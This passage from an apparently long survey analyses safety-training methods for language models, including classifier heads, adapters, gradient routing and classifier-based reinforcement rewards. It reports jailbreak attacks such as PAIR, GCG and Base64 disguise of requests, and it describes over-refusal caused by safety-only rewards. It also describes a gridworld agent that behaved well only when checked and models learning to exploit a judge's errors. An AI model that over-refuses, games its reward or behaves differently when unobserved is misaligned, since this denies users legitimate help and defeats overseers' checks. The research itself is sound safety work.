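| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 66.0% → 5.4% | 66.6% → 2.0% | 4.0% → 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 52.9% → 7.1% | 81.6% → 1.0% | 4.4% → 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 50.6% → 4.8% | 61.6% → 1.0% | 7.8% → 8.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.0% → 2.9% | 88.7% → 1.0% | 16.8% → 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.4% → 4.5% | 80.4% → 0.0% | 11.8% → 10.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 67.0% → 7.0% | 71.4% → 3.0% | 9.0% → 13.8% |

PreSafe also made two kinds of automated attack much less successful. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a request until the target model complies, and its success rate fell from 44–69% to at most 3.7%. GCG appends a string of characters found by an automated search, and its success rate fell from 26–53% to at most 6.1%. The attack prompts were ready-made, so these results don't show how well PreSafe would resist prompts optimised against the trained model.

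WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests in elaborate disguises, was harder. On a subset of 250 prompts, the ASR fell from 51.2–64.4% to 14.0–24.8%. Chen and colleagues ran their main tests at a temperature of 0.6. They found that the ASR on WildJailbreak rose markedly at temperatures above 0.8, where the model picks less likely tokens more often.

Over-refusal is a bigger problem than it may appear from the table. Alpaca's requests are ordinary, unlike the alarming-looking ones in a set like XSTest, so a model that refuses 11.4% of them would annoy its users. However, two of the six models refused fewer harmless requests after training. The main competitor, R2D, which trains the model to consider safety during its reasoning, refused between 37% and 72% of the same requests.

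**Reasoning.** On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the 7B model's score fell from 50.0% to 46.0% and the 14B model's from 56.7% to 49.3%, while the 8B model's rose from 40.0% to 47.3%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so seven points is about two problems, and none of these changes is strong evidence of a change in reasoning ability. Scores on MATH-500, a larger mathematics benchmark, moved by less than a point, and scores on graduate-level science questions rose by two to four points.

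After safety training, one of the 7B model's coding scores unexpectedly rose from 39.6% to 60.3%. SafeChain, a rival method without a head, raised it similarly, to 61.6%, so the gain probably came from fine-tuning on answers to harmless requests. That fine-tuning may also be masking some damage to other abilities.

In a further experiment, each DeepSeek model learned from its own reasoning-off mode. The trained 14B model failed to refuse 1.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 14.5% for its reasoning-off mode. The 8B model also did better than its reasoning-off mode, at 20.8% against 27.0%, and the 7B model roughly matched its own. The 14B and 8B models probably did better because the fine-tuning data also contained refusals, so they didn't learn safety only from the classifier's labels.

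### What the ablations establish

To find out what the head contributes, Chen and colleagues trained the 7B model again with the weight of the head's loss set to zero. On StrongReject, the ASR was 66.0% before training, 11.2% after training without the head, and 5.4% after training with it. On WildJailbreak, the corresponding figures were 64.4%, 53.6%, and 18.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 90% of the improvement on StrongReject but only 24% on WildJailbreak.

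The WildJailbreak difference is 87 prompts out of 250, or about 35 percentage points, which is far too large for the choice of prompts to explain. Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the comparison covers one model and includes no results from repeated runs. Still, the gap is so large that adding the head's loss almost certainly made this model refuse more disguised requests.

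That doesn't show why the head helps. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that it strengthens safety information in the hidden states, which then leads the model to refuse before it reasons. But the head may help just because it gives the decision to refuse more weight in training. A refusal takes perhaps 50 tokens, while a reasoned answer can take 2,000. At those lengths, 5,000 refusals contain 250,000 tokens and 3,000 harmless answers contain 6 million. If the training program averages the fine-tuning loss over tokens, refusals get only 4% of the weight. The head's loss instead counts each request once, whatever the length of the answer. A developer could test this second explanation by removing the head and giving more weight to the opening tokens of each refusal.

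It's also unclear what BERT adds. The developer already decides which requests to refuse when building the fine-tuning data, so every request has a yes-or-no label that the head could train on. A head trained on these labels might do just as well, since Cunningham and colleagues found little benefit from soft labels when they trained their probe. PreSafe's ablations don't include this comparison.

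Chen and colleagues tested direct distillation by training the 7B model with reasoning on to match the next-token probabilities of the same model with reasoning off, using forward KL. This improved safety only slightly and did worse than PreSafe on both benchmarks. They conclude that matching output probabilities isn't enough to transfer the safe model's decisions. This is too broad for the evidence, because the run replaced the classifier, the head and the loss all at once, and other forms of distillation might work better.

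### When the hidden states already contain the answer

PreSafe's explanation is less convincing if the target model's hidden states already contain information about harm before training, as they do in many models. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, built harm classifiers from the hidden states of ordinary chat models without changing the models. For each layer, they averaged the states at the last token of harmful prompts and, separately, of harmless ones. They classified a new prompt by its distance from the two averages, adjusted for how much the states normally vary in each direction, and combined the results from several layers.

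With four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method's average F1 over eight benchmarks ranged from 86.0% to 90.2%. WildGuard, the best dedicated classifier in the comparison, averaged 88.9%. On WildJailbreak, the classifier built from Qwen3-8B reached 92.0%, which means it caught at least 85% of the harmful prompts. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B itself failed to refuse 51.2% of the harmful prompts from the same collection. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different selections of prompts.

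This shows that the hidden states contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it. A classifier trained on outside labels can find patterns in hidden states that have no effect on what the model writes. Comparing reasoning modes gives better evidence that a model can have the ability to refuse and still comply. DeepSeek's 14B model failed to refuse 53.7% of StrongReject requests with reasoning on and 0.5% with it off. The weights are the same in both modes, so the model must already be able to refuse. A model that refused everything with reasoning off would also produce this gap, but the 14B model still solved 76.2% of the MATH-500 problems in that mode.

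Shorter reasoning doesn't reliably restore the refusals. As Chen and colleagues cut the allowed length from 1,024 tokens to a handful, the attack success rate on StrongReject fell steadily. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high down to 32 tokens and dropped sharply only when almost no reasoning was left.

If information about harm is already easy to extract, the head can fit the soft labels quickly with little change to the target model. A rough calculation suggests that 250 updates would be enough. Chen and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update if its gradient keeps the same sign. The head's learning rate is 0.0001, so each of its weights can move by about 0.025 over 250 updates. The 7B model's hidden states have 3,584 entries. If the average states of harmful and harmless requests differ by 0.1 in a typical entry, the head can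 separate their values of *g* by about 9, which is more than the rise of 3.3 needed to match the soft label in the earlier example.

The ablation shows that the head's loss did change the model's behaviour. The gradient may have changed the model early in training, before the head fitted the classifier's verdicts. Or the information may have been hard to extract from the average of the last layer's states, the only input to PreSafe's head. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' classifiers instead combine several layers and use the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole request.

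Chen and colleagues also measured how much each weight matrix changed, dividing the size of the change by the size of the original. The largest relative changes were in the parts of the feed-forward blocks that expand and gate the hidden state, mostly in the deeper layers. They interpret this as a sign that the head's gradient makes the model encode more safety information. But they compared the trained model only with the original, so the changes include those from ordinary fine-tuning, which might produce the same pattern by itself. Comparing the trained model with the run that had no head would help show which changes came from the head.

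Two experiments that need little compute could help explain PreSafe's benefit. A researcher could fit a new linear classifier to the averaged states of each of the original, fine-tuned and PreSafe models. If all three give the same accuracy on disguised requests, the head didn't add information about harm that a linear classifier can use. The researcher could also fit the head before training begins, with the target model frozen. If PreSafe then works no better than ordinary fine-tuning, its benefit came from the gradients the head produced before it was fitted.

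### What a request-only classifier misses

The head can only pass on judgements that the classifier can make. BERT's input is the request alone, so every possible answer to a request gets the same label. A question about how nerve agents affect the body has a useful medical answer and a dangerous one, but PreSafe cannot train the model to prefer the medical one. It can only make the model more or less likely to refuse the question.

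For the same reason, the head's loss doesn't cover harm that first appears during reasoning. If a harmless request leads the model to suggest something dangerous after 1,000 tokens, the soft label will still be low. A supervisor that scores the answer or the reasoning could detect this.

Chen and colleagues' classifier has further limits because it is a version of BERT that accepts at most 512 tokens and converts all text to lower case. Lowercasing destroys messages in Base64, a common way to disguise text, because Base64 is case-sensitive. They also asked GPT-5 for harmful requests in English, typically one or two sentences long, so a long document with a harmful instruction on its last page is very different from anything in the training data.

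### Transferring a safety adapter

A safe model's hidden states would provide a richer training signal than one probability per request. The developer would run the safe model and the model being trained on the same text and penalise the distance between their states at each token. For a model as wide as DeepSeek's 7B, that gives 3,584 target numbers per token. The states are compared directly, without a prediction head, so training can't lower the loss by changing only a head's weights. However, the model being trained has to copy everything in the safe model's states, including information unrelated to safety. The simplest version also requires both models to have hidden states of the same width.

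Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) include a term for matching hidden states in the *SafeGene* loss, but they set its weight to zero in the experiments they report. Their results therefore come from matching the safe model's outputs and don't show whether matching hidden states would help.

SafeGene is for companies that repeatedly fine-tune an open model for new tasks and lose some of its safety each time. The developer copies a safe model and makes the copy less safe by training it on 320 harmful examples. The developer then trains a LoRA adapter to make the copy behave like the safe model again, using safe replies to harmful requests, the safe model's next-token probabilities and ordinary replies to harmless requests. The developer keeps the adapter only in the 70% of layers whose hidden states are largest on harmful requests relative to harmless ones.

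To repair a model after task training, the developer adds this adapter and adjusts only one number per layer, the adapter's strength in that layer. This takes 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples. Because the adapter contains corrections for particular weight matrices, it works only on models with a compatible architecture.

Wang and colleagues tested five models on four tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. Task training raised the average ASR from 32.2% to 39.9%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4% with no loss of task accuracy. The reduction ranged from 4.4 points for Llama-3-8B to 21.5 points for the smaller Qwen2.5 model. Most of the reduction came from the adapter itself. On Qwen2.5-7B, adjusting the adapter's strength in each layer lowered the ASR by only 1.0 to 1.6 points.

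The absolute numbers depend heavily on the judge. With the classifier Beaver-dam-7B as judge, the average ASR for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 42.9% before the repair to 32.5% after it. A different judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, flagged 80 of 2,400 sampled answers as successful attacks before the repair (3.3%) and 11 after it (0.5%). Both sets of results show an improvement, but by the first the repaired model still gives a harmful answer to about a third of such requests, while by the second it is fairly safe.

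### Building the decision into the model

In PreSafe, the head doesn't directly control what the model writes, so the model could in principle predict the classifier's verdict without using it in its response. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) address this by building the verdict into the model. They split Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, into a lower and an upper half and inserted a module between them. The module computes a single safety bit (1 for a safe request, 0 for an unsafe one) from the lower half's hidden states. The upper half takes in this bit along with a few unlabelled bits that turned out to affect mainly wording and style.

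Training has two stages. In the first, the original model stays frozen while the new module learns to classify 18,000 safe and 18,000 unsafe prompts. In the second, the upper half learns to answer or refuse depending on the bit. Each of 9,000 harmless prompts appears twice, once with a helpful answer and the bit set to 1, and once with a refusal and the bit set to 0. Because the prompt is identical both times, the model has to use the bit to determine which response to give.

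The switch works on XSTest. The model refused every prompt when the bit was fixed at 0. When the bit was fixed at 1, the model answered 95.2% of the safe prompts and refused 39.0% of the unsafe ones, close to the original model's 94.8% and 42.0%.

The classifier that sets the switch works much less well. When it set the switch, the model refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only about a third of the safe ones. For example, it refused to explain how to kill a Python process. The 99.5% is therefore weak evidence that the frozen lower half already encodes information about harm that the original model doesn't use. A classifier that flags two-thirds of the safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones may mostly be reacting to alarming words.

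The training data probably encouraged this. The safe prompts came from Alpaca, which contains few alarming requests. The unsafe ones were prompts that had received at least one unsafe answer in an earlier dataset, so some of them may have been harmless questions that a model answered badly. More varied data might fix much of the problem.

On three sets of harmful questions, the average ASR fell from 24.1% to about 2.2%. The Safe Transformer did worse on one set with attack text added to the end of each question, where its ASR was about 19% to 20%. On the same set, a version of Llama that Feng and colleagues had fine-tuned only on helpful answers had an ASR of 5.8%. The new module also hurt the model's abilities, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 36.1% to 24.0%. These results come from a single 1-billion-parameter model, so we don't know whether larger models would lose as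 much.

The safety bit stays in the deployed model, unlike PreSafe's head. The company can inspect and log it, which is useful when a user complains about a refusal. But anyone with access to the weights can set it to 1.

### Choosing which weights learn

In PreSafe, the head's loss and the fine-tuning loss can both change any of the LoRA weights. This differs from gradient routing, which uses labels on the training data to decide which weights each example may change.

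Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, define it as a change to backpropagation, the procedure that carries the gradient backwards through the network. Let *v* be a value inside the network, and let the sum run over the values *u* that the network computes directly from it. For training example *i*, the routed gradient is

$$\frac{\widetilde{\partial} L}{\widetilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\widetilde{\partial} L}{\widetilde{\partial} u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

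If every *α* is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An *α* of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection for that example. The mask affects only what the network learns, not how it computes its output.

The usual purpose is to collect an unwanted ability in one part of the network and then delete that part. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of forests. They added extra neurons, steered learning towards those neurons on selected tokens in stories about trees, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the tree stories were labelled, this method removed more of the knowledge than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data, but the model performed worse on other stories.

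Deleting part of the network can remove knowledge learned from unlabelled stories because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the extra neurons help predict text about trees, they also help on unlabelled tree stories. This reduces the prediction error on those stories, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. The team also showed absorption in a second experiment, where they routed a single token, "California", to one entry of a language model's hidden state. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

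The results were more modest when Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens in a larger model, with 700 million parameters. Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss slightly more on ordinary text than on text about biological hazards. They then briefly trained the model on ordinary text to repair the damage, and retrained it on two examples about biological hazards. The loss on text about biological hazards was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text.

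Cloud and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour. They trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a small grid. The training program could check the outcome in only some episodes, and the agent could tell in advance which squares the program would check. With ordinary rewards, the agent avoided the ghost when the program was checking but went to a nearby ghost when it wasn't. Cloud and colleagues instead routed the checked episodes into separate diamond and ghost modules, then used only the diamond module. With checks on 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as many.

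The result is interesting because a language model that refuses only the requests its supervisor can recognise has a similar problem. But the result comes from a 5-by-5 grid, which is far simpler than a chatbot's setting. The method also requires the remaining module to behave sensibly by itself, and Cloud and colleagues warn that it often won't.

### How well routing tolerates wrong labels

Gradient routing is useful to a developer with an imperfect classifier mainly because it tolerates examples the classifier misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured this tolerance with an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). SGTM reserves a small set of neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted knowledge. Text with a confident "unwanted" label changes only the reserved weights. On text with a confident "wanted" label, the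 program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. If they had filtered out the labelled Spanish instead, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens, which counts as 100% leakage.

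For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest in this comparison was tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues also found evidence of absorption. When they ran unlabelled text through a trained model without masking, Spanish produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English did.

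The second experiment tested removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model, using labels with natural errors. Wikipedia's own topic classifier picked out the biology articles, but many articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology, so filtering by article leaves part of it behind. At any given level of performance on other topics, SGTM removed more biology than filtering did, even when the filter also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM needed about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

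The removal was also fairly hard to undo. After deletion, the model needed 350 steps of training on text that was half biology to reach the level of an ordinary model, the same number as a model that had never trained on the biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles. Undoing a standard method that removes knowledge after training took 50 steps.

Labelling harmless text as unwanted does more damage than missing unwanted text. The mislabelled text trains only the weights that the developer will delete, so the model loses what it would have learned from it, much as it would with filtering. Classifiers for hazardous text can be very imprecise. Shilov and colleagues cite one for dangerous biology that finds 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. A developer can reduce the damage by marking only the clearest cases as unwanted and leaving the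 doubtful ones unlabelled, since the method still works well when some unwanted text is missed.

PreSafe has no comparable protection, because a wrong soft label pushes the head towards the wrong verdict. But SGTM only removes knowledge, so it can't stop a model from writing a threatening letter, which takes no special knowledge, or from using dangerous information that an attacker puts in the prompt. Developers must also apply it while the model first learns the material, so those who start from somebody else's finished model can't use it. Redirection for Erasing Memory, which Schoepf and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this restriction by moving the unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons after training. According to Shilov and colleagues, it still works when the developer has identified only half of the harmful examples.

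## Using a safety classifier's verdict as a reward

Unlike PreSafe's classifier, a classifier that takes both the request and the answer as input can rate one answer above another. Reinforcement learning uses its verdicts as a reward to train the model to give the higher-rated answers more often.

### How scores become updates

Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The target model writes a group of answers to one request, often eight, and the classifier gives each answer a reward. The training program then computes each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. For answer *i* in a group of *G*,

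$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Leaving out some refinements, the update to the model's weights *θ* follows the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y_i$ to request *x*. An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. The classifier affects the update only through $A_i$, which is an ordinary number, so no gradient has to pass through the classifier. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

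Suppose someone asks a model how to get into a neighbour's locked flat, and the model generates four answers. Two are refusals, one suggests calling the landlord, and one explains how to pick the lock. The table compares a reward for safety alone with an illustrative reward that also counts helpfulness.

| Answer | Reward for safety alone | Advantage | Reward that counts helpfulness | Advantage |
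|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, helpful answer | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.41 |
| Unsafe answer | 0 | −1.73 | −1 | −1.41 |

With the first reward, a refusal earns as much as the helpful answer when the classifier judges both safe. Classifier mistakes can make refusals earn more on average. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of safe, helpful answers and no refusals, a helpful answer earns 0.95 on average and a refusal earns 1, so training will gradually favour refusing. With the second reward, only the helpful answer becomes more likely.

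The advantage is relative, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. This happens often with yes-or-no rewards. If a model answers a request safely 95% of the time, all eight answers will be safe in about 66% of groups. At 99%, they will all be safe in about 92% of groups. The model also learns nothing from a disguised request that it always answers harmfully, because there is no refusal for GRPO to reinforce.

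*CHASE* (2026) follows GRPO with supervised fine-tuning to deal with this problem. After GRPO, the model refuses some disguised requests some of the time. The developer samples several answers to each of these requests, keeps the best confirmed refusal, and fine-tunes the model on the refusals kept. These make up a third of the fine-tuning data. Another third is refusals of plainly harmful requests, and the last third is helpful answers to harmless requests, which *CHASE* found necessary at this stage to prevent over-refusal.

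GRPO also works for agents that use tools over many steps, where one reward covers the whole sequence of actions. Some of the text in that sequence, such as the contents of a web page, comes from the tools. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) excludes this text from the update so that the model learns when to check, act or refuse instead of imitating its tools.

### The Qwen3Guard experiment

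In October 2025 the Qwen team used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to train Qwen3-4B, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two rewards. The first, called guard-only, is the rule from the opening section, which gives 1 if the reasoning and the reply are both labelled safe and 0 otherwise. A "controversial" label counts as not safe here. The second, called hybrid, adds a helpfulness score *h* from WorldPM, a separate reward model:

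$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or the reply is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the reply is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose WorldPM scores the suggestion to call the landlord at 3 and scores none of the other answers below −5. The four rewards are then −5, −5, 3 and −10, and the advantages are −0.16, −0.16, +1.56 and −1.23, so refusals become slightly less likely. In a group with three refusals and one unsafe answer, however, each refusal gets +0.58, as before. The hybrid reward is still higher for refusing than for answering harmfully, and it reinforces a response better than a refusal only when the model happens to write one.

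The Qwen team sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt in WildJailbreak's training set, with reasoning on and with it off. They dropped every prompt whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, which left 13,700 samples with reasoning on and 6,700 with it off. They trained on these samples with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO.

The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak's evaluation set. The much larger Qwen3-235B and the WildGuard classifier graded safety, rather than Qwen3Guard, which had been used to train the model. WildGuard also identified refusals. All figures in the table are percentages. Arena-Hard measures how often GPT-4.1 picks the model's answers as better, AIME is the 2025 mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

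| Model | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refused | Arena-Hard | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off, original | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Reasoning off, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Reasoning off, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning on, original | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
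| Reasoning on, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Reasoning on, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only model became safe by refusing nearly everything. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, the model with reasoning off must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones. Its math scores didn't fall, so a developer who tracked only safety and benchmark scores could have missed the excessive refusals.

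All the training prompts were harmful, but adding harmless ones wouldn't have reduced the refusals much, because refusing those also gets the full reward.

The hybrid model is far more useful, and it refuses less than the original did with reasoning off. Since most of the test prompts are harmful, it must usually give answers that aren't refusals but that WildGuard still rates as safe. Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% of the hybrid model's answers unsafe with reasoning off and 16.6% with it on, compared with 0.3% for the guard-only model. It found about 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as WildGuard before training, and about seven times as many after hybrid training with reasoning off. The hybrid reward seems to have pushed the model towards borderline answers that graders rate differently.

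Qwen3-235B is also not fully independent of Qwen3Guard, the classifier used to train the model, because a version of Qwen3-235B helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. Any errors the two share would inflate the safety scores. The reasoning results are mostly reassuring, though the hybrid model's GPQA score with reasoning on fell by 4.7 points.

### Other ways to balance safety and helpfulness

The Qwen team chose the values of −5 and −10 by hand. An older method, Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the balance during training. It uses one model of helpfulness, *R*, and a separate model of harm, *C*, both trained on human comparisons. The goal is to make the average helpfulness as high as possible while the average harm stays below a limit *d*:

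$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d$$

In practice, the target model trains on the reward *R* − *λC*. The weight *λ* rises while the average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. A frozen classifier's probability of harm could replace *C*, and the developer would then set an acceptable level of harm instead of guessing at penalties. But because the limit applies to the average, the model can meet it and still give a few very harmful answers if most of its answers are harmless.

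Neither of these rewards depends much on how a refusal is written. In 2024 Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this with rule-based rewards. They broke the desired behaviour into short statements about a reply, such as that it apologises or lectures the user, and had a language model grade each statement. They added a weighted sum of the grades to the usual helpfulness reward. A developer can change the policy by editing the rules, without collecting new human comparisons.

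OpenAI later moved further away from training models simply to refuse or comply. In August 2025 it described safe-completions, a method it used for GPT-5. The reward penalises answers that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and otherwise depends on helpfulness. A refusal that gives a reason and offers a safe alternative can therefore score well. Under the hybrid Qwen reward, such a reply can score well only if the classifier doesn't label it a refusal.

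A simpler fix is to use different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. *InvThink* (2025) tests a version that subtracts 0.3 from the safety reward whenever the model refuses a prompt that the judge labels safe. Refusing such a prompt then gets a lower reward than an equally safe answer, while the reward for refusing harmful prompts stays the same. This depends on the judge labelling prompts correctly, because the model receives no penalty for refusing a harmless prompt that the judge labels harmful.

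Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, used a stricter rule on 9,100 training prompts:

- On 3,791 harmful prompts, an answer scores 1 if Qwen3Guard labels it safe and 0 otherwise.
- On 2,309 harmless prompts, it scores 1 only if it is safe and isn't a refusal.
- On 3,000 mathematics problems, it scores 1 if the final answer is correct.
- A reply without properly marked reasoning scores −1, and very long replies lose up to one point.

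The classifier receives only the final answer, so the reward doesn't discourage harmful reasoning that ends in a safe reply. Before this GRPO stage, the models learned to critique the safety of their own answers. The two stages together are called SInternal. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether SInternal would work better on models first trained on 72,000 "cunning" questions, mostly unrelated to safety. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Recommending walking ignores the purpose of the trip, which is to wash the car. They hoped that a model trained on such traps would also detect a harmful aim hidden in a harmless-looking request. This earlier training used no reward. Instead, the model learned from the token probabilities of a copy of itself that was given hints about each trap.

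The table gives the share of answers that Qwen3Guard rated unsafe or controversial. Strata-Sword contains plain and disguised harmful requests, and SafeDialBench consists of multi-turn conversations.

| Model and training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, original | 59.4% | 83.0% | 56.0% | 4.8% |
| SInternal | 28.6% | 39.7% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
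| Cunning questions, then SInternal | 18.5% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 38.4% | 82.0% | 63.0% | 4.0% |
| SInternal | 5.2% | 2.3% | 17.4% | 4.4% |
| Cunning questions, then SInternal | 5.0% | 2.0% | 23.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 34.3% | 77.0% | 65.0% | 4.0% |
| SInternal | 7.0% | 1.5% | 20.7% | 3.6% |
| Cunning questions, then SInternal | 4.6% | 4.1% | 17.0% | 2.8% |

SInternal lowered the average attack success rate from 62.0% to 17.4%, with almost no change in over-refusal. The cunning questions lowered it further, to 15.1%, but all of that improvement came from the DeepSeek model. On the two Qwen models, the average rose from 9.0% to 9.4%. Wang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

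The large drop from SInternal also calls for some caution. The same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard supplied the rewards and graded the results, so a model that had learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes would look safe. The training prompts also included harmful ones from WildJailbreak, where the Qwen models had their best results. On SafeDialBench, which is further from the training data, the trained Qwen models still failed in 17% to 24% of conversations.

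### Probabilities or yes-or-no verdicts

A yes-or-no verdict gives the same reward to an answer that the classifier barely accepts and one that is obviously harmless. If the classifier gives two answers harm probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, both score 1. A reward of one minus the probability gives them 0.55 and 0.95, so GRPO can favour the second.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward using Jev, a commercial judge that answers a fixed question with a probability. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step. On harmful prompts, the reward was either one minus Jev's probability of harm or a yes-or-no version with a threshold of 0.5. On harmless prompts, it was one minus the probability that the answer was a refusal. A third version added Jev's helpfulness score on harmless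 prompts.

The table shows results at the end of training for two runs with each reward. HarmBench measures attack success, and OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless prompts that look harmful. The last column is the share of ordinary instructions on which a judge preferred the trained model to the original.

| Model and reward | HarmBench attack success | OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | Preferred to the original |
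|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama, yes or no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Llama, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen, probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

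On HarmBench, the probability reward clearly beat the yes-or-no reward in only one of the two Llama runs. The answers the models wrote during training are stronger evidence that the probability reward works better. With the yes-or-no reward, the share of answers to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe fell from 17.1% to 16.5% in one run and from 19.5% to 12.4% in the other. With the probability reward, it fell from 10.3% to 3.0% and from 13.9% to 4.0%.

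Much of the difference probably comes from groups with identical rewards. On Llama, 92% of the harmful-prompt groups had identical rewards under the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. Lee and colleagues add that the remaining yes-or-no groups produce an oversized signal, because their rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.41 early in training, compared with 0.06 for probabilities. This claim seems doubtful because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which largely removes the difference in scale.

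When the rewards are probabilities, the same division can magnify tiny differences. If four refusals have harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.004, the differences are almost certainly meaningless, but the advantages are +0.82, 0, +0.82 and −1.63, about as large as those that separated safe from unsafe answers in the first example. A developer could avoid this by ignoring groups whose scores are nearly equal, though Lee and colleagues didn't test that.

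Helpfulness fell sharply when the reward didn't measure it. On ordinary instructions, the average length of Llama's answers fell from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other, and a judge usually preferred the original model. Adding the helpfulness score to the reward fixed this on Llama and mostly fixed it on Qwen. It didn't fix over-refusal on borderline prompts, which reached 70.2% in one Qwen run even though the reward discouraged refusing harmless prompts.

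Lee and colleagues also measured the share of answers to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe but Jev passed with at least 93% confidence. This share fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probabilities. It rose in both runs that used the yes-or-no reward, from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%, which suggests that the model was learning to exploit Jev's mistakes. The true shares are uncertain. Two annotators who checked 60 such answers from two of the probability runs judged only 13.3% harmful, and they often disagreed.

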